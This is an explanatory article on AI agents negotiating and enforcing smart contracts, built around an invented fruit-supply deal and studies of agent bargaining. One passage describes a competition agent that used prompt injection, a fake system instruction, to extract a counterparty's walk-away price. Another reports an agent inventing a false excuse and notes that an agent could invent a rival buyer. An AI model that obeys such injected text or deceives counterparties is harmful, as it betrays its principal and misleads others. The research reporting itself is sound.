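# Smart contracts negotiated between AI agents, and how they can respect human social norms

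## Smart contracts, AI agents and social norms

A smart contract is an agreement written as a program that carries out its own terms. An AI agent is software, now usually built on a language model, that pursues a goal by taking actions without step-by-step instruction. The idea of the smart contract dates from the 1990s, but software has been able to haggle in ordinary language for only a few years. With smart contracts, two agents can negotiate terms and put them into effect before any person has looked at them.

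Smart contracts between AI agents raise two questions. The first is how agents can bind themselves to a deal, so that each side can rely on it even if the other later wants to escape. The second is how the terms can be acceptable to people, including those who had no part in the deal. Answering the first does not answer the second, because a program can enforce a harsh bargain as reliably as a decent one.

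### Agents and principals

An agent acts on behalf of a person or organisation, which economists call its principal. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, a study of how agents may affect markets, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues count as principals both the shopper who uses an assistant and the business whose sales agent deals with it. They use Google's Deep Research to show how an agent differs from older software. A search engine returns a list of articles for the user to read and assess. Deep Research takes an instruction in plain words, searches, weighs the results, searches again and writes a report, without anyone approving the steps in between. A trading agent works in much the same way, but makes offers instead of searches. The other party to the deal, called the counterparty, may be a person, a firm or another agent.

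An agent is of little use unless it takes its principal's side. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) point out that someone who gives an agent their bank login does not want it to donate to charity on its own initiative, or to accept a poor price because the counterparty asked nicely. The agent also needs to know what its principal wants. Shahidi and colleagues note that the principal may be unable to state every preference, and that the agent may misread those that are stated. They expect agents to serve home sellers more easily than buyers, because a seller cares mainly about price and speed, whereas a buyer may care about the commute, the schools, the layout and dozens of other things.

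### Szabo's vending machine

The computer scientist Nick Szabo coined the term "smart contract" in 1994. *Smart Contracts* (Szabo, 1996) defines one as "a set of promises, specified in digital form", together with the procedures by which the parties keep them. Szabo called these contracts "smart" only because they do more than paper ones, and wrote that "no use of artificial intelligence is implied".

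Szabo's example of a primitive ancestor of smart contracts was the vending machine. It takes in coins and dispenses a product and change by a fixed rule, so the buyer and owner can deal with each other without trusting each other. To deter theft, the till should contain less money than a thief would have to spend on breaking in. Szabo proposed extending this approach to all sorts of digitally controlled property by building contract clauses into hardware and software so that breaking them becomes expensive. He contrasted reactive security, such as a court that steps in once somebody has broken a promise and somebody else has proved it, with proactive security, such as a combination lock that makes the breach expensive in the first place. He thought software could make contracts more proactive but would never remove the need for courts altogether.

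Most smart contracts now run on a blockchain, a shared record that many computers keep jointly so that no single party can quietly alter it. *The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026), a proposal for agents that own assets and trade for themselves, describes how one agent might hire another for a computing job. The hiring agent pays into a smart contract, which holds the money in escrow, meaning that it keeps the money until a set condition is met. The hired agent does the work and submits a cryptographic proof of completion. The same program that sets out the agreement and holds the money then checks the proof to determine whether the work is done, and releases the payment.

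That works for a computation because the proof is data, but it doesn't work for a delivery of fruit, because a program on a blockchain has no access to a loading bay. It depends on an oracle, a source that tells a smart contract what has happened in the outside world. An oracle might be a warehouse scanner, a carrier's tracking record or a weather service. Xu also relies on oracles to meter the electricity that agents buy. Using an oracle brings back some need for trust, because whoever controls the scanner has a good deal of control over the money. Szabo expected smart contracts often to involve trusted outsiders, both intermediaries who help with performance and arbitrators who settle disputes, and he wanted designers to limit how much the parties expose to them.

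### The crate contract

The example from here on is an invented deal in which a retailer's agent and a grower's agent negotiate the supply of 1,000 crates of fruit a week for twelve weeks. The grower will not accept less than 8 dollars a crate, and the retailer will not pay more than 12. Any price between those figures suits both of them better than no deal. The agents are bargaining over how to split the 4-dollar difference on each crate, which comes to 48,000 dollars over all 12,000 crates.

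Suppose the agents settle on 10 dollars. The retailer's agent puts the whole 120,000 dollars into escrow at the start, and the two agents agree that each day of lateness costs the grower 500 dollars. In simplified form the program might look like this:

```
on signing:
    move 120,000 from retailer to escrow

for each of the 12 weeks:
    when the oracle reports 1,000 crates delivered:
        days_late = days between due date and delivery (0 if on time)
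        penalty   = 500 × days_late (10,000 at most)
        pay (10,000 - penalty) from escrow to grower
        pay penalty from escrow back to retailer
```

If a delivery due on Tuesday arrives on Thursday, the grower receives 9,000 dollars and the retailer gets 1,000 back. Nobody sends an invoice or argues. The grower does not have to worry about late payment, and the retailer does not have to chase the grower for compensation.

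The program has no rule for a lorry that arrives with 990 crates, or with 1,000 crates of which half are mouldy. If a week's crates never come, the oracle never reports a delivery and the retailer's 10,000 dollars stay in escrow permanently. If a flood closes the only road, the penalty still grows by 500 dollars a day, as it would if the delay were the grower's fault. A careful programmer could write a rule for each of these cases, but would have to think of the case first.

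The two principals may also not know what is in the program. Szabo warned of "smart fine print", actions by the software that one party to the deal never sees. His example was supermarket payment terminals, which did not show shoppers whether the shop was linking their names to their purchases. Even the clerks did not know. A grower who lets an agent negotiate is at least as removed from the details as those shoppers were.

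### Norms, laws, values and preferences

Take the flood again, and suppose that buyers in this trade customarily give a regular supplier a few days' grace when the weather is to blame. No statute requires it. A buyer who docked the money anyway would hear about it, and might find growers slower to help the next time fruit was scarce. This is a social norm, a shared standard of acceptable conduct that members of a group expect of one another and enforce by disapproval or worse. (Philosophers and economists have more exact theories of what a norm is, which come later.)

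A law, unlike a social norm, applies whether or not people agree with it. If the state caps the pesticide residue on fruit, an inspector can seize a consignment over the limit even when everyone in the trade thinks the cap is absurd. Values belong to individuals and concern what they hold to be good or important, whatever others expect. The grower may believe that throwing away edible fruit is wrong, even if every neighbour does it. Preferences carry less weight than norms, laws or values. The retailer would like its deliveries on Tuesdays, but would have no complaint against a grower who offered Thursdays.

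The distinctions matter because an agent learns about these things in different ways. The retailer can tell its agent about Tuesdays. The residue limit is in a published text. The grower's feeling about waste might come out in conversation, if the agent asks. Norms are harder to learn because a principal seldom thinks to mention what everybody in the trade already knows. Occasionally a principal does turn a norm into an instruction. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), an experiment in which agents bought and sold belongings of the AI company's employees, one participant explained that the other traders would be coworkers, so it was important "to be thought of as nice and not a haggler". Another participant told his agent to "negotiate hard and lowball at first".

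Norms are also hard to reconcile with privity, one of the aims that Szabo set for smart contracts. Privity means that knowledge of a contract, and control over it, should spread no further than its performance requires. Szabo also wanted the parties to be able to observe each other's performance, prove it to an arbitrator and enforce the terms, but outsiders other than the chosen intermediaries and arbitrators should have no say in enforcement. This sensibly protects the parties from eavesdroppers and meddlers, but outsiders are the people who keep a norm going. The growers down the road who hear how the retailer behaved during the flood have no standing in the contract, and neither do the pickers whose week's wages may depend on the penalty. If the terms are secret and the program runs by itself, their disapproval can't affect how the contract is carried out.

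### Agents in trade

In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase argued that the costs of using a market explain much of why firms exist and how they organise themselves. These costs come from finding out prices, negotiating, writing contracts and checking that the other side keeps to them. Shahidi and colleagues observe that AI agents may come to do these jobs for very little. A retailer today would probably send forty small growers the same contract rather than pay a buyer to negotiate separately with each. With agents on both sides, forty different contracts might cost hardly more than one. However, Shahidi and colleagues caution that markets may get worse even when it makes sense for each participant to use an agent, particularly where agents serve the people they represent imperfectly or where deals affect people outside them.

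*Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (PYMNTS, 2026) names Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone among the firms whose AI negotiators already handle binding supplier deals, in greater numbers than any human team could. Of all current uses, this is the closest to the crate contract. Consumer agents are also spreading, despite some resistance. *Agentic AI* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that Walmart encourages shopping agents on its site, while Amazon blocks Muse, the agent Meta released in September 2026. In one security firm's data, Muse accounted for an average of 72 per cent of daily agent requests, and 84 per cent of those requests went to product and search pages, which is better evidence of browsing than of buying. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that the analysis firm Chainalysis counted more than 138 million agent payments on a single blockchain,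 Base, but the count does not show how many of them followed a negotiation.

*Project Deal* is more informative about the bargaining. Anthropic gave the AI agents of 69 employees 100 dollars each and let them trade for a week without a human approving any deal. The agents struck 186 deals worth just over 4,000 dollars in total, and the employees then handed over the goods. One employee received a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. No smart contract enforced the deals; the parties were colleagues, and their employer had promised that the exchanges would go ahead.

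In at least one small case, AI agents have also negotiated a deal and linked it to automatic enforcement. Unchained, a cryptocurrency news outlet, reported in 2026 that agents from the company ClawBank had negotiated the scope, price and deadline of a job, signed the agreement electronically and linked it to a smart contract, so the deal existed as both legal prose and code. The job was a logo with one milestone, and the account comes from the companies involved.

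*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) considers what a whole economy of such deals might look like. It uses the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets where agents trade with one another. It classifies these economies by whether somebody designed them or they emerged on their own, and by how permeable they are, meaning how far events inside them can affect the human economy outside, and vice versa. A laboratory market with play money is designed and nearly sealed. The crate contract is at the opposite extreme, because it involves real fruit and real money in a market that nobody planned. Tomašev and colleagues believe that agent trade is moving towards that extreme, and that no firm or government can stop this alone, since permeability results from everyone's combined choices.

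In one scenario from Tomašev and colleagues, two personal assistants try to book the same holiday accommodation. One user cares most about the beach and the other about public transport. The first assistant gives way in return for a payment in a currency made for agents, and later spends it on something its user wants more. Smart contracts could enforce bargains like this one. If deals are that easy to make, agents may renegotiate constantly, and Tomašev and colleagues foresee "high-frequency negotiation" by analogy with high-frequency share trading. The dangers are similar too. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading is thought to have set off a sudden market collapse, faster than people could react. In a permeable agent economy, a similar failure would reach ordinary firms and households.

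Tomašev and colleagues also expect stronger agents to win better terms. *Project Deal* supports this, at least among one company's staff. In parallel runs of the market, Anthropic assigned some participants a smaller model. The same seller sold the same broken bicycle to the same buyer for 65 dollars when using the stronger model and 38 dollars when using the weaker one. Participants rated the fairness of the two models' deals almost identically, so most of those who got worse terms did not notice. Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving every user an equal budget of agent currency to bid on shared resources, an idea from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. They concede that a more capable agent might still bid more cleverly, and that people without agents would need some other protection.

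Above all, they want safeguards in place before agents act, because agents can make thousands of decisions in the time a person takes to read one. In the crate deal, the program or the agents that write it must already allow for floods when the road closes.

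## How agents bargain over terms

The crate contract gets a flood clause only if one of the two agents asks for it during the negotiation. Each agent starts with its principal's instructions. The retailer might specify the quantity, the delivery day and the most it will pay, 12 dollars a crate. Economists call such a limit a reservation price. The grower's, the least it will accept, is 8 dollars, and neither agent knows the other's. The prices between the two limits form the zone of possible agreement. If the grower needed at least 13 dollars, there would be no such zone, and both agents should end the negotiation.

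### From instructions to acceptance

In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues break a negotiation into steps that a computer can run thousands of times. Each agent receives its role, its price limit, a formula for its gain and some advice, such as to open aggressively and make smaller and smaller concessions. The seller posts a price, the buyer answers, and they take turns for up to ten rounds. On its turn, an agent writes private reasoning and then issues up to three commands. It can make an offer, accept or reject one, send a message, look up past prices, wait or quit. The negotiation ends when an agent accepts or quits, or when the rounds run out.

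In the crate deal, the grower's agent might open at 13 dollars and the retailer's agent might offer 7. The grower's agent comes down to 11.50 and mentions that the price includes delivery. The retailer's agent raises its offer to 9, and a few exchanges later it accepts 10.

Bergemann and colleagues separated messages from offers because ordinary talk leaves it unclear what anyone has promised. If the retailer's agent writes that it paid 9 dollars last year, it could be making an offer, hinting at one or sharing market information. In the Yale system, only the offer command counts as an offer. Agents that plan to put their deal into a smart contract need a similar rule, since the program has to contain one definite price.

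The technical standards that agents now use to communicate don't govern the terms they agree to. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol connects an agent to tools and data, and Google's Agent2Agent protocol lets agents find one another and hand over tasks. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) point out in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* that both standards cover the transport of messages and leave an agent free to agree to a terrible deal. They propose a layer of software that checks every message against the rules of the negotiation before the counterparty receives it. In their trials, with 30 negotiations per condition on each of two models, structured rules raised the rate of agreement slightly, from about 97 per cent with one model and 93 per cent with the other in free conversation to 100 per cent. The checks also made the outcomes less variable.

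Poor instructions may do more damage than poor rules. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a sequel to Project Deal, employees spent about five minutes telling the company's model, Claude, what they liked to read, and agents then traded books for them. When agent and employee each ranked the same ten books, they agreed on 61 per cent of pairs, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Anthropic concluded that the market fell short mostly because agents lacked information about their people, and less because they traded badly. A retailer can state its price limit in one line, but a five-minute interview would probably miss a custom such as allowing a few days' grace after a flood.

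### Three models of bargaining

The zone does not settle the price. In the alternating-offers model, which the economist Ariel Rubinstein published in 1982, the cost of waiting does. Two sides take turns proposing how to divide a sum, and each refusal uses up a round. A discount factor, δ, measures patience: at δ = 0.9, a dollar that arrives one round later is worth 90 cents now. The proposer offers the other side exactly as much as it could get by refusing and making the next proposal itself. Let x be the share that the first mover keeps when it proposes, and y the share that the second mover keeps when it proposes. Then:

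```
1 - x = δ2 · y
1 - y = δ1 · x

which gives   x = (1 - δ2) / (1 - δ1·δ2)
```

If both sides have a patience of 0.9, the first mover gets 0.1/0.19, or about 53 per cent, of the amount at stake. A grower's agent that opens the crate negotiation would get 53 per cent of the 4 dollars at stake, for a price of about 10.11. If the grower's patience is 0.95 and the retailer's is still 0.9, the grower's share rises to 0.1/0.145, or about 69 per cent, and the price to 10.76. Even if the retailer's agent opens, the more patient grower still gets 10.62, so patience affects the price much more than the first move does here. But fruit spoils, which makes the grower less patient. If the grower's patience is 0.9 and the retailer's is 0.95, a grower who opens gets only 9.38.

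In Rubinstein's model, the bargainers know each other's limits and patience, and they settle on the first offer. Real limits are usually private. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when limits are private, no voluntary procedure can in general guarantee every worthwhile trade without an outside subsidy, so some good deals will fail however clever the agents are.

In 1950, the mathematician John Nash left out the haggling and asked which agreement would meet a few reasonable conditions, for example that no other deal is better for both sides and that two parties in identical positions get the same. The answer is the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over their outside options, meaning what each would get without a deal. For the crates, the product at a price of p dollars is (p − 8)(12 − p), which is 3 at 11 dollars and reaches its maximum of 4 at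 10 dollars.

If another buyer offers the grower 9 dollars, Nash's product becomes (p − 9)(12 − p), which peaks at 10.50, so the grower gains 50 cents a crate without accepting the offer. In Rubinstein's model the rival offer changes nothing, because a grower who expects about 10 dollars from the retailer would never leave for 9, and the retailer knows it. Without a rival buyer, the two theories give nearly the same result. When both sides have a patience of 0.99, Rubinstein's first mover gets 50.25 per cent, while Nash's solution is an even split.

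Neither theory tells an agent that is unsure of the other side's limits what to offer next. In 1998 Peyman Faratin, Carles Sierra and Nicholas Jennings published simple rules for this, including some that depend on the time left. Say the grower's agent opens at 12 dollars and plans to reach its floor of 8 by the deadline T. Its asking price at time t is:

```
price = 12 - 4 · (t/T)^(1/β)
```

The number β determines the pace of concessions. The last column of the table shows the price at which the two agents would agree if the retailer's agent raised its offer steadily from 8 dollars to 12 over the same period.

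| Grower's pace | β | Asking price halfway to the deadline | Agreed price and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 1 | 10.00 | 10.00, after 50% of the time |
| Late | 0.5 | 11.00 | 10.47, after 62% |
| Early | 2 | 9.17 | 9.53, after 38% |

Conceding late instead of early earns the grower about an extra 94 cents a crate, or about 11,300 dollars over the contract. However, if both agents concede late, the price returns to 10 dollars and they need 71 per cent of the available time to reach it. An agent that holds out also risks losing the deal if the other quits first.

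### What language adds

Before language models, automated negotiation systems exchanged offers over a fixed list of issues, such as price, quantity and delivery date, and scored every combination in advance. Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) observe in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* that this misses the strategic behaviour that emerges in natural language. A fixed list is also rigid. If it contains only a price and a daily penalty, the grower's agent cannot propose a flood clause. In ordinary language, the agent can explain that the river closes the road most springs, ask why the retailer wants Tuesdays, and offer a lower price in return for a few days' grace.

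Talk also affects the price. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the crate contract, with 9,840 negotiations between agents on nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer and a seller bargained over a quantity of goods and a total payment, and only the buyer knew whether demand would be high or low. When Liang and Xu removed the messages and left only numerical offers, the buyer's share of the gains between two copies of OpenAI's GPT-5-mini rose from 41.9 to 51.3 per cent. With Google's mid-tier and top models, the change favoured sellers. Liang and Xu also found agents appealing to fairness in their messages while reasoning privately about their own gain.

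Agents can also make things up. In Project Deal, one agent arranging a day out with a colleague's dog said it had replied slowly because it had been busy moving house. Anthropic suspects that the model was playing the part of a person online. The false excuse did no harm, but if a grower's agent invented a rival buyer, it would be claiming a false outside option, which could be worth money under Nash's account of bargaining.

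Language also lets one agent attack another. In a prompt injection, somebody hides instructions in a text so that the agent reading it obeys them. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) describes an international competition in which contestants wrote the instructions for negotiating agents, which then held more than 180,000 negotiations with each other. An agent named Inject+Voss claimed more value than any other. According to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), it sent what looked like a system instruction asking the other agent to list three offers, from its opening to its best and final, and promised that the answers would stay hidden. A retailer's agent that obeyed would reveal its 12-dollar limit, and the grower's agent could then hold out for 12 dollars.

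### Deals that lose money

In Liang and Xu's study, agents reached a deal in 98.9 per cent of negotiations and realised 95.4 per cent of the possible gains. They took about three rounds, more than the one or two that theory predicts, but a round between two programs lasts only seconds.

Agents that usually reach agreement can still make bad agreements, though. Liang and Xu instructed every agent to refuse a contract that would lose it money. The lowest tier of models nonetheless produced such contracts in 19.2 per cent of negotiations, against 0.6 per cent for the middle tier and none for the top. Most of these contracts came from two older models that do not reason step by step before answering, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini (with a rate of 36.2 per cent) and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B (20.0 per cent). Sarker and colleagues found a similar divide in a harder game, where five parties negotiated and one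 of them secretly wanted the talks to fail. With reasoning switched off, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Mini reached agreement in 99.5 per cent of games, but the rate of agreements that gave some party less than its minimum was 67.8 per cent, compared with 14.7 per cent with reasoning on.

Liang and Xu recommend that weak models have an automatic profit check before any deal goes through. This is easy for the grower, because one line of ordinary code can refuse any price under 8 dollars. It is harder for the retailer's agent, because its profit depends on how much fruit customers will buy. In Liang and Xu's data, 79 per cent of the loss-making deals came from buyers who paid more than they could expect to earn. Private shoppers also risk overpaying, on a smaller scale. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes a buyer who hoped to spend 500 dollars on an iPhone, but whose agent haggled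 the price down from 1,000 dollars to 900 and then bought it.

Pressure from a strong counterparty makes these errors more common. Bergemann and colleagues included cases in which no price could suit both sides, and most agents rightly left without a deal. But when OpenAI's reasoning model o3 was the buyer, sellers running on GPT-4.1 sold at a loss in 11.5 per cent of such cases, compared with an average of 2.3 per cent across all opponents.

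The best models negotiate much better than the weakest ones. *PieArena* (2026), a benchmark that draws on 167 human negotiation sessions at an elite business school, found that leading agents now negotiate at the level of MBA students.

### Patience, opening offers and warmth

Liang and Xu's experiment also tests Rubinstein's theory, because they gave the agents discount factors and let both sides know them. With an impatient buyer (discount factor 0.4) and a patient seller (0.9), the theory predicts that the buyer will get about 13 per cent of the gains, but the buyer got 40.2 per cent. With the figures reversed, the theory predicts about 91 per cent for the buyer, who got 70.9 per cent. Patience shifted the result in the direction Rubinstein predicted, but with all nine models the split was more even than the theory predicts. Patience accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in the buyer's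 share that the design could explain, but the design explained only about 15 per cent of the total variation.

Even so, a grower with ripening fruit might gain by telling its agent to bargain as if it had all season. A human bargainer's patience reflects the real cost of waiting, whereas an agent's patience is whatever its principal writes into the instructions. Liang and Xu call the figure in the instructions "strategic patience" and the true cost of delay "economic patience". Both agents in the experiment knew both figures, so it did not test whether a counterparty would believe the bluff.

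Opening offers also matter a lot. Bergemann and colleagues had five models, all now superseded, play buyer and seller against one another in 15,000 negotiations over goods from Craigslist and Amazon listings. As a seller, o3 opened at about three times its own cost, while the others opened at about twice theirs. It then came down faster than any other seller. It took 77.0 per cent of the gains and still closed 95.6 per cent of the deals that were worth making. A grower's agent that copied it would open at 24 dollars a crate, double what the retailer can pay. As a buyer, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded quickly, kept 24.3 per cent of the gains and closed the fewest deals, 86.4 per cent. o3's success partly reflects the set-up, because everyone's instructions encouraged aggressive openings and the rules let the seller name the first price. But Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026),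 in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, also found that opening offers largely determined the final terms. Their agents worked out accurately what the other side wanted but failed to use it to get a better deal.

In the competition run by Vaccaro and colleagues, the language model GPT-4.5 scored each contestant's instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth and for dominance. The best-known finding is that agents with warmer instructions reached more deals. More dominant agents earned more points when they reached a deal, but created less value for the two sides together. MIT Sloan gives the example of "The Art of the Deal", an agent whose instructions demanded ruthless tactics. Other agents kept walking away from it, so it did badly even for itself.

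An agent can be warm without giving way on price. One successful entry, Therapist 2.0, had instructions to build rapport above all and then use everything it learned to extract "every drop of value". Gemini 2.5 Flash lost out because it changed its offers too quickly, which a polite agent doesn't have to do. Before each negotiation, the overall winner, NegoMate, ranked its goals and set a point at which it would walk away. It placed in the top tenth for claiming value and near the very top for creating value and for the other side's satisfaction.

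The warmth result calls for caution because contestants wrote their instructions freely, and the warm ones may have been better in other respects. The rankings also counted how satisfied the other agent said it was, which favours friendly agents by design. Inject+Voss took a lot of value but ranked in the bottom 4 per cent on that measure.

### Unequal agents

One side of a deal will often have a better agent than the other. Anthropic built Project Deal partly to find out what happens then. Before the trading week, Claude interviewed each of the 69 employees for less than ten minutes about what they would sell or buy and at what price, and Anthropic turned the answers into instructions for their agents. It then ran four copies of the market at once. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's leading model at the time. In the other two, each employee had an even chance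 of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. People handed over the goods afterwards in only one of the markets, an all-Opus one, which produced 186 of the 782 deals made across all four.

Many items sold in more than one market, so Anthropic could compare prices for the same item. On average, Opus sellers got $2.68 more than Haiku sellers, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers. These differences are substantial given that the median price was only $12. A lab-grown ruby sold for $65 when Opus was the seller and $35 when Haiku was. Employees with Opus also completed about two more deals each than those with Haiku. Employees were assigned models at random, but which deals went through was not random, so the price gap may be somewhat exaggerated if Opus was also better at finding good opportunities.

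Participants hardly noticed these gaps. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's, a split that could easily be chance. With so few people, Anthropic can't rule out that some sensed a difference. But participants were ranking the results of all four markets side by side, and a grower with a single contract has nothing to compare it with.

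Telling an agent to be tough did not make up for a weaker model. Sellers who asked for aggressive bargaining got about 6 dollars more per item, but almost all of this came from their higher initial asking prices. Aggressive buyers paid no less. In Project Swap, Anthropic re-ran each market dozens of times with different models and instructions, and the model again mattered more than the instructions. This is compatible with the results of the competition, where every agent ran on the same model and only the instructions could make a difference. It may also be that "negotiate hard" is too vague to help, while a patience setting or a preparation routine gives the agent something definite to do.

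A stronger model can still bargain poorly against some opponents. Liang and Xu found that the stronger of two OpenAI models earned more as a seller. GPT-5.2 earned an average of 931 dollars when selling to GPT-5-mini, which earned 680 when selling to GPT-5.2. This pattern did not always hold between companies. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max was one of the most capable models in the study, yet as a seller it kept only 27.3 per cent of the gains against the top models of Google and OpenAI. A grower choosing an agent would therefore need to know how it performs as a seller, preferably against the agent that the retailer uses.

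Research described by Stanford HAI found that weaker sellers made up to 14 per cent less profit than sellers in negotiations between equals. Stanford HAI worries most about small suppliers whose large customers automate their purchasing. A small grower selling to a supermarket chain is in this position.

### What company use shows

According to Liang and Xu, Walmart uses agents from the company Pactum to negotiate with thousands of suppliers over "tail spend", the many small purchases that seldom justify a human buyer's time. They add that Boeing, BP and other large buyers use similar services. PYMNTS reports that Walmart's contracts are binding, so the company evidently trusts software to make commitments on its behalf, at least when each contract is small.

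Such use is weaker evidence of how well the agents bargain. MIT Sloan also names Walmart as a user but does not give the terms Walmart obtained or describe how its suppliers fared. A buyer's agent may also be dealing with a person, so a large number of automated deals does not necessarily mean that agents are bargaining with each other. Companies can also put controls around an agent, such as approval rules, cost databases and a required human signature above a certain sum. Liang and Xu deliberately left these out to see how the models behave on their own. Good results at Walmart would reflect the agents and the controls together, and a grower who buys an agent off the shelf may not get the controls.

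## What makes an agreement binding

Once the two agents have agreed on 10 dollars a crate, the grower still has to send good fruit and the retailer still has to pay for it. Either might gain by defecting, which in game theory means breaking an agreement or refusing to cooperate for one's own benefit. A commitment is a promise that the promiser has backed with a penalty or made impossible to break, so the other side can rely on it without trusting the promiser's character.

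### Why a promise may fail

The prisoner's dilemma is the simplest model of the problem. Suppose each week the grower can pack good fruit or hide bad fruit under the top layer, and the retailer can pay in full or invent complaints and pay less. Both choose at the same time. Each cell of the table lists the grower's payoff first.

| | Retailer cooperates | Retailer defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Grower cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
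| **Grower defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the retailer pays in full, the grower gets 5 by cheating and 3 by being honest. If the retailer cheats, the grower gets 1 by cheating and 0 by being honest. The grower does better by cheating in either case, and so does the retailer, so they end up with 1 each when they could have had 3. Promising to cooperate beforehand doesn't help, because the promise doesn't change any of the payoffs.

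Now add a contract under which anyone who defects pays the other side an amount t. If both defect, the two payments cancel out.

| | Retailer cooperates | Retailer defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Grower cooperates** | 3, 3 | t, 5 − t |
| **Grower defects** | 5 − t, t | 1, 1 |

The grower prefers to cooperate when:

```
the retailer cooperates:   3 > 5 - t,   so t > 2
the retailer defects:      t > 1
```

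When t is greater than 2, both conditions hold, and cooperating is the grower's best choice whatever the retailer does. The table is symmetrical, so the same is true for the retailer. If t is 2.5, for example, a side that cheats alone earns only 2.5. If both sides understand this, neither cheats, so neither pays the penalty.

The payment has to exceed what a party gains by cheating an honest partner, here 5 − 3 = 2. The crate contract fails this test. If another buyer offers 13 dollars a crate one week, the grower can take in 13,000 dollars instead of 10,000 by selling there. The program deducts its lateness penalty only from the payment for a delivery, so a grower who never delivers pays no penalty and keeps the extra 3,000 dollars. To remove the temptation, the grower's agent would have to put up, for each week, a deposit of more than 3,000 dollars that would go to the retailer if the crates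 never came.

A deposit also helps ensure that the defector pays the penalty t. The table is accurate only if t is paid, but a party willing to cheat on the fruit may also be willing to cheat on the penalty. Someone or something other than the defector therefore has to be able to collect it, such as a court, a trading platform or a program that already holds the money.

### Paying first

Both sides move at once in the prisoner's dilemma, but in trade one side usually has to spend money before the other does its part. The second side can then exploit the first, a problem economists call hold-up.

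Suppose the grower's 8-dollar minimum covers 6 dollars for growing the fruit and packing it in crates printed with the retailer's name, and 2 dollars for delivery. Once the fruit is in those crates, any other buyer would pay only 3 dollars for it. The retailer can now go back on the agreed 10 dollars and offer 4. The grower can't recover the 6 dollars already spent, so the grower's agent does best to accept: after delivery, the retailer's offer leaves 2 dollars, compared with 1 from another buyer. Altogether, the grower has spent 8 dollars to earn 4. A grower who expects this will turn down the original deal, even though it was worth 4 dollars a crate to the two sides together.

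Hold-up can also hurt the buyer. If a retailer has paid for the whole season in advance, the supplier might raise the price in week three, when the retailer's shelves are empty.

Escrow protects the grower from a retailer that reopens the price, because the retailer deposits the money before the grower packs anything. Paying in instalments protects the grower less. If the retailer pays after each delivery, the grower never has more than a week's fruit at risk, and a retailer that fails to pay loses the remaining deliveries. But after the final delivery in the twelfth week, the retailer has no more deliveries to lose by not paying.

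### Contracts between learning agents

The penalty t works in a table with four cells. In *Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues (2024) asked whether the same idea works in much more complicated settings. Multi-agent reinforcement learning trains several programs together, each of which learns by trial and error to increase its own reward. They easily learn to exhaust a shared resource or leave others to clean up, because doing so increases their own reward even though it harms the group.

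The setting is a Markov game, in which the situation changes step by step depending on what the agents do. The game is fully observable if every agent can see the whole situation. *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* (2022), an earlier version of the work, adds a stage before play begins. One agent proposes a contract, which is a rule for moving reward between the agents depending on what happens, and any other agent can veto it. The transfers always add up to zero, so a contract can only redistribute reward.

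Haupt and colleagues proved that if the game is fully observable and the range of possible contracts is rich enough, every subgame-perfect equilibrium gives the group the highest total reward it can get. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a set of strategies that no player would gain by abandoning at any point, even after an unexpected move. Because the result holds for every such equilibrium, rational agents cannot get stuck in a bad one.

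This is because the proposer has to give each of the others just enough to stop them from using their veto and keeps the rest, so it wants the total to be as large as possible. This also makes the result unfair. In the table above, each side gets 1 without a contract. If only the retailer's agent can make a proposal, it can offer a contract with a heavy penalty for cheating and a fee of 1.90 that the grower pays when both cooperate. The grower's agent should accept, since 1.10 is more than 1. The total is then 6, as high as it can be, but the retailer gets 4.90 of it and nearly all of the gain.

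It also matters that either player can veto the contract, because the prisoner's dilemma remains unsolved if each player can only commit to payments on its own, without the other's consent. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites this result from Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie (2005).

Full observation is the condition real trade is least likely to meet. If a scanner counts crates but cannot detect mould, no payment can depend on mould. If an inspector would catch bad fruit only half the time, the cheat pays only half the penalty on average, so t in the table has to exceed 4 instead of 2. Haupt and colleagues found that when agents can see only part of the situation, richer contracts still raise the group's total reward but no longer guarantee the best possible result.

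The theorem applies to perfectly rational players, but programs that learn by trial and error may never try the contract that would help them. To address this, Haupt and colleagues developed a training method that draws on multi-objective reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to pursue several goals at once. They tested it in single-move games and in simulations of traffic, pollution and shared resource management.

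### Binding without a penalty

Two parties that expect to go on dealing with each other may not need a penalty, because a cheat loses the future business. How much the future has to matter follows from a theorem that Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues prove in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026). Suppose the grower and the retailer play the game in the first table again and again, and each will defect for ever once the other has cheated. With δ as the discount factor from one deal to the next:

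```
cooperate for ever:   3 / (1 - δ)
cheat now:            5 + δ / (1 - δ)

cooperating is at least as good when
δ ≥ (5 - 3) / (5 - 1) = 0.5
```

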